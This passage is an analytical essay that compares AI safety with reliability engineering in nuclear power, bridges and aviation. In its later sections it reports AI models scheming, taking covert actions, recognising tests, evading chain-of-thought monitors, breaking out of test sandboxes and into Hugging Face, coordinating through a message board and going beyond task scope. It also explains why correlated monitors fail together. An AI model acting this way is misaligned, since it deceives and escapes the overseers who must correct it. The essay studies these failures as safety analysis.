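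After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, counted 35 American reactors with General Electric's type of containment and nine with containments that used ice. Three reactors with the earliest version of General Electric's containment had melted down in the accident. Their containments leaked, and hydrogen wrecked several of the surrounding buildings. But Hanauer's memo dealt with broken pipes, not with a tsunami that cut off power and cooling for days. A larger containment might have gained time without preventing a release.

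### Why Chernobyl had no full containment

The Soviet RBMK reactor, the type that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, had only a partial containment. It held its fuel in hundreds of separate water-filled channels, and the space around the core could withstand the steam from two burst channels. If more burst at once, the pressure would lift the 2,000-tonne cover plate and tear open the remaining channels. The authoritative account is the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7.

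Popular accounts attribute the RBMK's design to manufacturing limits. According to a blog post, *The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record*, the RBMK dates from the 1950s, when Soviet industry could not make steel vessels large enough for such cores. But the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors* dates the design work to 1964–66, and a Soviet commission whose report appears in INSAG-7 found that the government approved the program in 1966. Chernobyl's planners also considered a rival design that used a pressure vessel. The difficulty was making enough of them. Macleod (2016) writes in *Chernobyl* that only one factory, in Leningrad, had the expertise, whereas local suppliers could provide most of an RBMK.

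The Soviet commission found that planners chose the RBMK because the equipment was available, although it had come out worst of three options on engineering and economic grounds. Macleod puts its actual cost at 250–270 roubles per kilowatt, against 190–210 for the pressure-vessel design. Cost therefore does not explain the choice of reactor, but it probably did count against a full containment, since the RBMK's core was nearly 12 meters across and the building would have been enormous.

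The designers also had a technical justification. *Why Is the US So Anxious to Unlearn the Lessons* (Lyman, 2026) recounts that American regulators who reviewed the Soviet safety analysis found that it treated only pipe breaks below the reactor as credible, so the pipes above it had no containment. Like the RBMK, some Soviet pressure-vessel reactors lacked containments, and two at Novovoronezh were still running without them in 2011, according to *Thin Steel Line* (Lavelle, 2011).

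Secrecy better explains why known faults went uncorrected. Boiling in an RBMK could increase the power, which caused more boiling. Inserting the emergency control rods could also briefly raise the power in the lower part of the core, because the rods had graphite sections. Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered the rod problem in 1983. The chief design engineer told the other plants and promised changes but made none. The operators at Chernobyl did not know the causes of an earlier accident at an RBMK near Leningrad. The organizations that developed the RBMK also worked on nuclear weapons and brought the same secrecy to civilian reactors, according to the Sakharov Foundation's *Chernobyl*.

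Soviet officials first blamed the operators, and the IAEA's advisers accepted much of this account in 1986. INSAG-7 shifted the emphasis to the reactor's design and to what the group called safety culture, the attitudes and practices that put safety first throughout an organization. It described a weak regulator that could not resist pressure for production. Until 1984 the body that supervised nuclear safety belonged to the same ministry responsible for the reactor's design. Macleod writes that a later report absolved the two operators at the controls, but INSAG-7 does not go so far. It still called critical actions by the operators "most ill judged," particularly the changes they made to the test on the spot. Contrary to a familiar charge, it found that the rules allowed the staff to switch off the emergency cooling with the chief engineer's approval, and that this had no effect on the accident.

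Reason's *Chernobyl Was a Communist Disaster, Not a Nuclear One* (2026) states a popular view in its title. INSAG-7 partly supports that view, but American officials had also withheld awkward test results. The United States, however, had public hearings, outside advisers whose reports the AEC had to publish, and insurers that could refuse cover. The Soviet ministry had no commercial rival, but its production targets rushed it much as competitors would have. After the accident, Soviet engineers fitted better control rods, cut their insertion time from 18 seconds to 12, and changed the fuel, so they evidently could have done at least some of this earlier.

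### Why one utility's accident threatened the others

Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there made the same mistake, but nobody passed an effective warning to Three Mile Island.

After the accident, regulators suspended new operating licenses for months and ordered changes at every plant, including those of utilities that had done nothing wrong. Since 1975, federal law had also required reactor owners to help pay for damages from a large accident at any plant. One careless operator could therefore put at risk the billions of dollars that every other utility had invested in reactors.

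In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams of experienced staff inspect member plants and grade them, and chief executives learn one another's grades in private. The utilities' own insurer reinforced the system by tying its terms to INPO's judgments. In 1987 regulators closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had slept on duty. INPO then sharply criticized the owner's management, and the owner's top executives left in 1988.

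In this case builders added a safety margin themselves and wanted other builders to have it too. But most American utilities held regional monopolies and sold power at regulated prices, so a utility that explained its mistakes to a neighbor lost no customers. AI companies compete for the same users and may not want to explain theirs. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) also had the backing of a regulator that could shut plants down. Even with INPO and the regulator in place, lax oversight let the Davis-Besse plant come close to a serious loss of coolant in 2002, according to Lyman.

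### The Quebec Bridge

On August 29, 1907, the unfinished Quebec Bridge fell into the St. Lawrence River and killed 75 workers. It would have had the longest span of its kind in the world. Theodore Cooper, an American engineer, supervised the design from New York. He had lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet and allowed higher stresses in the steel than were customary. The Phoenix Bridge Company, which designed and built the steelwork, did not recalculate the weight for the longer span. By the time the error was discovered, much of the steel was already finished, and Cooper accepted the extra stress.

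That August, inspectors saw that some of the large compression members near the pier were bending. An engineer traveled to New York to warn Cooper, who telegraphed the company's office in Pennsylvania to put no more load on the bridge. Nobody stopped the work in time, and the bridge collapsed the same afternoon.

A Canadian royal commission traced the collapse to the design of those compression members and to errors of judgment by Cooper and Phoenix's chief designer. It ruled out a lack of ordinary professional knowledge, neglect of duty and a desire to economize as direct causes. So the builders wanted a strong bridge and wrongly thought they were building one. No rival was pushing them, and the error ruined their reputations. An independent check could have caught it, but Cooper had objected when the government proposed one. The company behind the project was also short of money, and no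 one had tested compression members on this scale.

After the Quebec Bridge collapsed in 1907, the Canadian government appointed a board of engineers for the replacement, and the board more than doubled the steel in the main compression members. In the 1920s Canadian provinces gave professional associations the power to register engineers, and in 1925 Canadian engineers held the first ceremony at which new engineers accept an iron ring as a reminder of their duties. The collapse was at most one cause of these two changes, though people often credit it with both. The profession had campaigned for control over its membership since before 1907.

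### The Boeing 737 MAX

The builder of the Quebec Bridge misjudged a danger without pressure from a rival, but at Boeing such pressure is easy to trace. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its popular short-haul jet with engines that burned much less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft. But in July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, agreed to buy 260 jets from Airbus, and within weeks Boeing decided instead to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s.

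The new engines were larger, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward, which tended to push the nose up at steep angles. Boeing countered this with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the tail surface. MCAS relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft carried two.

Boeing also wanted airlines to move their pilots from older 737s to the 737 MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if regulators required such training. Drawing attention to MCAS would have made that requirement more likely, and Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

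In October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, which crashed off Indonesia. The US Federal Aviation Administration then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime, but let the aircraft keep flying with new instructions for pilots. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in the same way in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

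Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX after two crashes, for 20 months in the United States, and the direct cost to Boeing was about $20 billion. The risk of such a loss should have been enough to make Boeing design the aircraft safely, but the managers who hurried the design did not expect the crashes. Competition explains why Boeing rushed an old airframe back into service and played down the new software, MCAS, but not why MCAS relied on a single sensor. Boeing's eventual fix compares both sensors, as an earlier version of MCAS on its military tanker already did, so a more careful company could have answered Airbus with a safe 737.

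### Who supplied the margins

Builders adopted some margins voluntarily. Engineers applied safety factors to bridges before the law required it, and Cooper himself had written widely used specifications. Nuclear companies refused to proceed without insurance. These margins protected the builders' own money or reputation, and builders could foresee the need for them.

Most of the other pressure for safety came from outsiders. Containment spread because the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) would not otherwise let utilities build reactors near cities. Congress forced the AEC to publish its advisers' reports, and Canadian provincial legislatures decided who could call themselves engineers. Insurers reinforced the safety grades that utilities gave one another, and aviation regulators kept the 737 MAX grounded until Boeing changed its flight-control software to use both angle-of-attack sensors. Most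 of these measures followed an accident. Containment is the important exception, because Teller's committee and its successors demanded protection before any commercial reactor had failed.

A defender of the engineering comparison can reply that these industries did become reliable. American airlines had no major fatal crash from early 2009 to early 2025, and large bridges rarely fall under ordinary traffic. Reason reports that the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, describes Chernobyl as the only commercial nuclear power accident to kill people through radiation. That claim is slightly too strong, since Japan's government has accepted that radiation caused one Fukushima worker's fatal lung cancer, and two workers died after a 1999 accident at a Japanese fuel plant. Chernobyl killed about 30 people within months, and Lyman cites projections of tens of thousands of cancers across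 Europe. Even so, nuclear power has killed few people for the electricity it has produced.

The reply is right that self-interest made these industries safer, but only once accidents had shown companies what they stood to lose and regulators had penalized careless ones. That took decades, and society survived every failure. An AI company that faced a failure as severe as a loss of control might not get a second attempt, and Teller rejected trial and error for the same reason.

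Reliability can also make a margin look unnecessary. In 2018 American regulators began to accept "functional" containment for new reactor types, in which other design features may replace a containment building. In March 2026 they let TerraPower, a company Bill Gates co-founded, build a reactor in Wyoming without a containment structure. Lyman, who works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, attributes the change to cost. Developers answer that their designs need the building less, because TerraPower's liquid sodium coolant does not have to be under high pressure and another company relies on heat-resistant fuel. They may be right, but neither company has run its reactor yet, and much of the evidence therefore comes from calculation, as it did for Teller's committee. The committee responded to the same uncertainty by asking for an empty zone that grew with the reactor's power.

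## What reliability engineering demands and what AI developers can show

A builder that wants a safe system for its own sake still has to find out whether its system is safe. The builders of the Quebec Bridge did not find out in time that theirs was unsafe. Similarly, an AI developer can hold back a dangerous model only if it can tell that the model is dangerous, which is premise 2 of the argument for holding back unilaterally.

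*A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025) lists statistics, failure analysis, the investigation of accidents and near misses, and long-term maintenance planning among the methods of reliability engineering, and says the discipline became central to manufacturing after the Second World War. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes describes the strict version his colleagues used for things that had to work in exotic places, such as a sensor package for a probe that flew into the sun's corona. Byrnes does not claim to be an expert, but the steps he describes are clear enough to apply to a bridge and then to an AI model.

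### The steps, for a bridge and for a model

Reliability engineering starts with a specification, an exact statement of what the thing must do in every situation that matters. A bridge's specification might limit the deck's sag to 40 millimeters under four loaded trucks. AI developers write specifications too. A reply to Byrnes's essay describes much of the safety work on current chatbots as writing a giant document on how the model should behave when a user asks for a bioweapon, asks for medical advice, or asks whether it is conscious. The document grows as models become more capable. It is harder to check a model against this document than to measure a bridge's sag, because careful readers can disagree about whether an answer was good medical advice.

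Engineers also need to know the conditions a structure will face, such as traffic, wind and river ice. The designers of London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge that opened in June 2000, missed how walkers would respond to a slight sideways sway. Walkers adjusted their steps to it, which made the sway worse, and the bridge closed two days after it opened. It reopened in 2002 with dampers. An AI agent's conditions include every website and program it can reach. A developer can narrow them by isolating the agent in a test environment, but the isolation can have gaps, as it did in Anthropic's tests.

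The next step is to model how the behavior of the whole follows from its parts. A bridge engineer starts from the strength of the steel, works out the force on each beam, and predicts how the finished bridge will behave. The Phoenix Bridge Company got this prediction wrong for the Quebec Bridge because it used an outdated figure for the bridge's weight. An AI developer knows the exact value of every number that makes up its model, but nobody can work out from those numbers whether the model will break into a company's server. Training adjusts the numbers until the model does well on its tasks, and researchers who study the result can explain only fragments of it. Byrnes thinks the field is nowhere near the understanding this step requires.

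That model includes the chance that parts will fail, so engineers can also use it to determine how much margin and redundancy the design needs. They can set a margin by dividing the strength of steel by three, but an AI model's honesty has no unit that would allow the same calculation. Redundancy is easier to apply to AI. A bridge with six girders may survive the loss of one, and an AI developer can set a second system to monitor the first.

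Tests then check the predictions as well as the product. Suppose engineers expect four trucks to make the deck sag 20 millimeters, and it sags 32. The bridge passes, since the specification allows 40. A careful engineer would still stop and find out why, because something in the bridge differs from the calculation and might matter more under another load. Byrnes says that good tests produce a lot of measurements for this purpose, and that nobody really trusts a product until full-scale tests match the predictions too. AI developers run many tests, but usually have no prediction to compare with the score. They can forecast fairly well how much better a larger model will get at predicting text, but not which bad habits it will pick up.

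Throughout the build, inspectors check that each weld matches the drawings and that the drawings meet the need. This step transfers best to AI development. Anthropic inspected its training environments in this way in April 2026 and found ordinary defects.

All of this depends on people who take care when nobody is watching, and on organizations that study their own near misses. Byrnes thinks AI companies generally lack the ability, culture, time and even desire to work this way. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in autumn 2026 and made a similar complaint. He said AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that frontier labs needed the rigor of a nuclear plant, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He blamed the culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI replied that it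 keeps strengthening its safety practices.

### Can anyone write the specification?

Byrnes gives two answers to whether any of this applies to human-level AI, and they are in tension. The first is that nobody could specify the actions of an AI that founds and runs a company, just as nobody in 1994 could have written Jeff Bezos instructions for a cloud computing business, which did not exist yet. The second is that developers need the engineers' steps anyway, because once such systems are spreading around the world and have a chance to entrench their own power, people may get no second try. Byrnes suspects that a usable specification would describe the system's motives rather than its actions, but he says he does not know how to write or test one.

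Byrnes also doubts that the long written specification Achiam asked for would help, at least as a list of prohibitions. A clever AI that obeys only the letter of the list will find loopholes however long the list is, and for an AI that obeys the spirit, a single line telling it not to do bad things would work just as well. This is a good objection to relying on the list to control a system smarter than the people who wrote the list, but a weaker one to using it to judge a system, because testers need to agree on what counts as a failure. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model went beyond the scope of its tasks, and a company can measure that only after deciding what the scope is.

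Some replies to the essay propose more modest goals. One commenter suggests that AI developers could aim for 99.99% reliability on narrow tasks, much as vehicle engineers make brakes that work without solving every problem that traffic causes. Another would reserve the strongest systems for closed settings, such as proving theorems that a computer can check. That would avoid most of the specification problem, but developers would have to give up the general-purpose agents they are racing to sell.

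A commenter who has worked on large computer systems puts more faith in redundancy, arguing that if 99.9% of the copies of an AI in a data center behave well, the task resembles building a reliable institution out of unreliable people. Three monitors that each miss one bad action in 100 would together miss only one in a million if they failed independently. But copies of one model share its weaknesses. If one bad action in 1,000 fools all three monitors, the combined miss rate cannot fall below one in 1,000. AI agents can also coordinate with one another, as the ones that broke into Hugging Face did through a message board.

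Others would specify only what must never happen. One commenter cites the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, whose methods start from unwanted outcomes and work back to the system states that make them possible. For example, if lightning must not strike a device, the design has to prevent the device from being outdoors in a thunderstorm. Another suggests a switch that cuts the power to a data center, because engineers understand switches and can test one without understanding the AI.

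OpenAI did something like this in October 2026 when it cut its most advanced models off from the internet during training. An outside connection is a forbidden state that an engineer can check for, whatever the model's goals. This restriction suits training better than use, since customers want agents that can go online. A power switch helps only if someone knows when to use it, and OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in after it had been going on for days.

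### Thirty thousand clean trials

A developer that cannot predict a model's behavior can still run the model many times and count the failures. Suppose that it fails with probability *p* in each trial and that the trials are independent. The probability of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To see how high a failure rate remains plausible after a clean record, set that probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

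Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, its true failure rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence, because a system with a higher rate would produce such a record less than one time in 20. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

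| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million |

AI developers can run many more trials than bridge builders, who can't test 30,000 copies of a bridge. If each trial is a task that takes an agent eight hours, 30,000 trials would take about 27 years one after another, but a developer running 1,000 copies of the agent at once would finish in ten days.

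Detecting rare failures still takes many tests. Anthropic's review found three break-ins in 141,006 test runs, or about one for every 47,000. At that rate, a developer that ran 30,000 of the same tests would have a better than even chance of seeing no break-ins.

Large-scale use makes reliability harder to demonstrate. A failure rate of one in 10,000 means 100 failures a day in a product that handles a million tasks a day. To be 95% confident of expecting less than one failure over a given number of uses, a developer needs three times as many trials without a failure, according to the rule of three. That much testing is unnecessary for a fault that the developer can notice and repair, but it matters for a loss of control, which might be irreversible.

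Aviation can't rely on testing alone either. Regulators want a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be rarer than about one per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 300,000 years for one aircraft. So manufacturers measure how often each part fails and calculate how often enough parts would fail together to cause a catastrophe. AI developers have no such calculation and have to rely on trials.

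### When the tests do not resemble the use

The rule of three also assumes that the trials are representative, meaning that they resemble a random sample of the situations the system will meet. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system was tested and those in which it is used. Let *s* be the share of real uses that are unlike anything in the tests, and let *q* be the failure rate in those uses. The overall failure rate is then

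(1 − *s*) × *p* + *s* × *q*

Suppose that 30,000 trials without a failure have brought the estimate of *p* down to one in 10,000, that 1% of real uses are unfamiliar, and that the system fails in a tenth of those. The overall failure rate is then about 0.11%, 11 times what the tests suggested. More trials of the same kind would barely help, because the rate would still be 0.1% even if *p* were zero. The developer needs information about *q*, which these tests don't provide.

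Byrnes answers the commenter who likes narrow targets with the example of a car that is 99.99% reliable on a warm, dry indoor track but might work 10% of the time, or never, in cold rain. He calls the car reliable but not robust. He thinks the same is true of language models, since after years of work nobody has made one that users cannot trick into breaking its rules. An engineer who understands tires and brakes can use results from a dry track to predict how the car will perform in the rain, but otherwise someone has to test it in the rain.

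One objection is that AI will improve gradually, so developers can fix each generation's faults before the next one arrives. Byrnes replies by comparing this to the fear that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb of a tenth the size and then one of a fifth would do little to settle that worry, because the small tests do not show where the danger begins. The Millennium Bridge behaved a little like this. When engineers later had growing crowds walk across it, the sway stayed small until the crowd reached a critical size, then grew quickly.

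Byrnes's analogy depends on the danger in AI having a threshold of that kind, which nobody has established. If the danger grows smoothly instead, weaker models will give some warning, and the break-in at Hugging Face could be an example. But smooth growth would help only developers that test for the right things, and Anthropic's checks before release missed how severe its models' misalignment was.

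Engineers deal with unfamiliar loads partly by forbidding them, as when a sign tells heavy trucks to keep off an old bridge. A developer can similarly limit who uses a model and which tools it can reach, then widen access as evidence from real use comes in. An agent's value lies largely in unfamiliar work, though, so each limit gives up some of that value in a way that a weight limit on a country bridge does not.

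### A bridge does not recognize a load test

Steel bends by the same amount under a given load whether or not it is being tested, but an AI model can sometimes recognize a test and may then behave differently. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness.

OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, to study what both call scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while it pursues something else. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the researchers found "covert actions," in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task, in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They then trained two OpenAI models to read and reason about written rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

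That thirtyfold drop is some evidence for Achiam's view that written rules are worth the effort. But 0.4% is still 40 times the one-in-10,000 rate in the testing example, and OpenAI reported that rare but serious failures remained. It also warned that part of the improvement might come from models getting better at noticing tests. The researchers had reason to worry, because models took fewer covert actions when they thought they were being tested.

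Clean trials are weaker evidence when a model can recognize tests. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Of 30,000 clean trials, only 3,000 then show how it behaves when it doesn't recognize a test, and the upper bound on its failure rate in that situation rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. If it recognizes every test, the trials give no bound.

Newer models have made the problem worse. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report, notes that GPT-6 Astra was already highly aware of tests, sometimes without writing anything that showed it. He concludes that, unless OpenAI changes course, people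 should assume that later versions always know when they are being tested. His conclusion goes further than the published comparison, but a developer that wants to rely on its tests would need some way to rule it out.

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test, as one of Anthropic's did when it attacked a real company. Training a model to suspect that everything is a test could therefore make it more dangerous.

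In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had discovered the discrepancy by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. AI developers can partly copy this method by monitoring models in real use. But Volkswagen's engineers knew what their software did and could remove it, while AI developers can't delete evaluation awareness from a model in the same way because nobody wrote it as code.

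### Safety cases

In several industries a company has to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The main claim for a bridge might be that it can safely carry 40-ton trucks for 50 years. The engineers would split that claim into smaller ones about the steel, the foundations and the inspections, and support each with calculations or measurements. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries and considers how it should work for frontier AI.

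*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release. Practice has lagged behind. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a literature review, finds that frontier developers' safety practices often do not fit established risk management and may undermine it.

In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman describes an early attempt at such an argument without an underlying calculation. His team made a few dozen small claims about the model's alignment and about the monitoring that should catch it if it misbehaved. They identified nine pathways to harm and wrote a couple of pages on each, arguing that the risk was low. A reader can check each step, but the argument would omit any pathway that nobody thought of. Teller's reactor committee guarded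 against such omissions by trying to think of worse accidents itself.

On September 28, 2026, three days after announcing its second pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behavior that is complex in new ways.

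Much of the evidence OpenAI asks for concerns how developers set up training. They would use AI agents and human reviewers to find faulty tasks, so that a model does not earn rewards for cheating. They would also track whether models recognize tests, and set thresholds above which work cannot continue. Automated graders would not see a model's chain of thought, because a model punished for bad reasoning might learn to hide it rather than change its behavior, and monitors would lose a useful signal. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

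OpenAI wants developers to attack their own sealed environments with partly trained versions of the new model, close the gaps they find, and keep records of what agents do that nobody can edit later. A live monitor would alert a person on call, and if nobody responded in time, the training run would stop automatically.

The automatic stop matters because a monitor that catches nearly everything also raises many false alarms. If one action in 10,000 is bad and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, staff will see about 100 false alarms for every real one. Tired staff might then start ignoring the alerts.

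Before a training run starts, someone from another team would look for holes in the safety case and write a dissent, which the training team would have to answer. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the run then needs approval from reviewers who include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto it. Auditors would have enough access to check the argument. A newly discovered flaw that might invalidate the safety case would trigger a plan to pause every affected run. After a serious incident, the company would publish its findings and, as soon as possible, tell any outsiders it had harmed.

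If OpenAI had followed these rules in the summer of 2026, the Hugging Face break-in would probably have been shorter, and the Australian government would not have waited almost three months to hear about its own case. But most of the evidence concerns the barriers around a model, just as a leak test concerns a reactor's containment building. The proposal includes little that would predict what the trained model will do without those barriers, as a beam calculation predicts how a beam will behave under load. OpenAI's reviewers are also its own employees, whereas Teller's committee did not work for the companies building reactors.

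Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the full proposal would put the industry far ahead of where it is now. He doubts that it would be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, and he dislikes its reliance on lists of known risks. He would also count an attempt to break the rules as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it. Reliability engineers would agree, because they investigate near misses as well as accidents. Nobody made good use of the near miss at Davis-Besse, where a valve stuck.

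OpenAI has since let some outsiders in. On November 16 it signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, and two groups that study the inside of AI models, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to test four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
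- Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. In September, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's offer to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee.

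Apollo's claim about detectable reasoning may be the hardest to support, because GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitors of its reasoning better than its predecessor did in some tests. OpenAI has acknowledged that monitoring becomes harder as models grow more capable. Its later proposal, which the Greek outlet InfoCom reported on December 1, would require developers to show adequate safeguards before a model crosses each set capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

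OpenAI favors setting the thresholds with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, combined with other tests. Bridge engineers in any country can compare loads in tonnes, but Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the gains that models make by reasoning in steps. The figures OpenAI has published come from its internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

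## Disputed estimates of the risk

When testing cannot supply a failure rate, a developer has to rely on its beliefs about the risk. From the same tests and incidents, one developer may conclude that a catastrophe is coming while another sees only a bug. The second will not hold back, however much it values its own survival. So premise 2 requires that developers both see the warning signs and believe them.

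Bridge engineers can usually estimate how likely a beam is to fail, because steel mills record the strength of each batch and highway agencies weigh trucks. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a probability deserves trust if it comes from a record of similar events or from a well-tested theory. Extinction by AI has neither, so estimates of its probability rest on personal judgment.

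### What AI researchers answered

The best-known figures come from surveys that Katja Grace has led at AI Impacts. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she ran them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 people answered it. Their median answer was 5%, and the mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

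AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article in Portfolio, reports that the team emailed 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies (a 10% response rate) and analyzed 1,580 of them. It gives the median answer to the same question as 10% and the mean as 18.3%. A quarter of respondents said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more, according to the writer Richard Hanania in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, who concludes that the field cannot agree on anything.

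The doubled median probably overstates the change. The mean rose by only two points, and people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift among respondents near the middle can move the median from 5% to 10%. The survey team also thinks the sample underrepresents researchers at frontier companies, which publish less than they used to. All the answers predate the break-ins of 2026.

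The question is broad. "Disempowerment" includes futures in which everybody survives, and the question sets no deadline, so one respondent may be thinking of this decade and another of the next few centuries. Wording can also greatly change the answers in this survey. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked when machines could take over every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2098. The survey team has no clear explanation for the 56-year gap.

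Some respondents who took the risk seriously did not want to slow down. In the December 2024 round, 34% said a faster global pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 29% chose the current pace, and 34% chose a slower one. In a newer survey, reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. The summer's incidents may have changed some minds, but the two surveys asked different questions, so comparing them does not show how many.

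### Forecasters are less worried

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, puts similar questions to AI experts and to superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a round that asked for the probability of a catastrophe, caused directly by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population. The median expert gave 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. The median superforecaster gave 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%. Both groups roughly doubled their estimates when the institute told them to assume rapid progress.

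In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 169 superforecasters and subject experts together for a forecasting tournament. The institute's later paper, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, finds the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so their track records don't show which group to trust. This result doesn't tell us much about 2100. Waiting until 2030 will not settle the dispute over that year's risk either, because if no catastrophe happens by then, both the 0.1% and the 0.3% estimates will be consistent with the outcome.

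Many of the published figures cluster around 10%, although they measure different things. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts in late 2025, participants gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The study's examples of a catastrophe were a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion, and a bad enough computer worm could cause a loss that large.

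AI models now give the same estimate. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters 18% of the time, so the models are probably repeating published polls. A developer that asks its own model will therefore mostly not get an independent estimate.

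### Figures from inside the companies

Several heads of AI companies have given their own estimates. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly," which covers more than extinction. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has said 10% to 20% and, at another time, 20%. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind says only that the risk is not zero. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in 2025 that the underlying risk was fairly high but that he was optimistic because people would rally to meet it.

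Pichai's answer shows why these figures are hard to use. A forecaster who expects governments to intervene will give a lower number, and an AI developer who reads that number as a sign that no intervention is needed has misunderstood it. Engineers don't have this problem when they calculate a beam's strength, because the strength does not depend on whether anyone reads the calculation.

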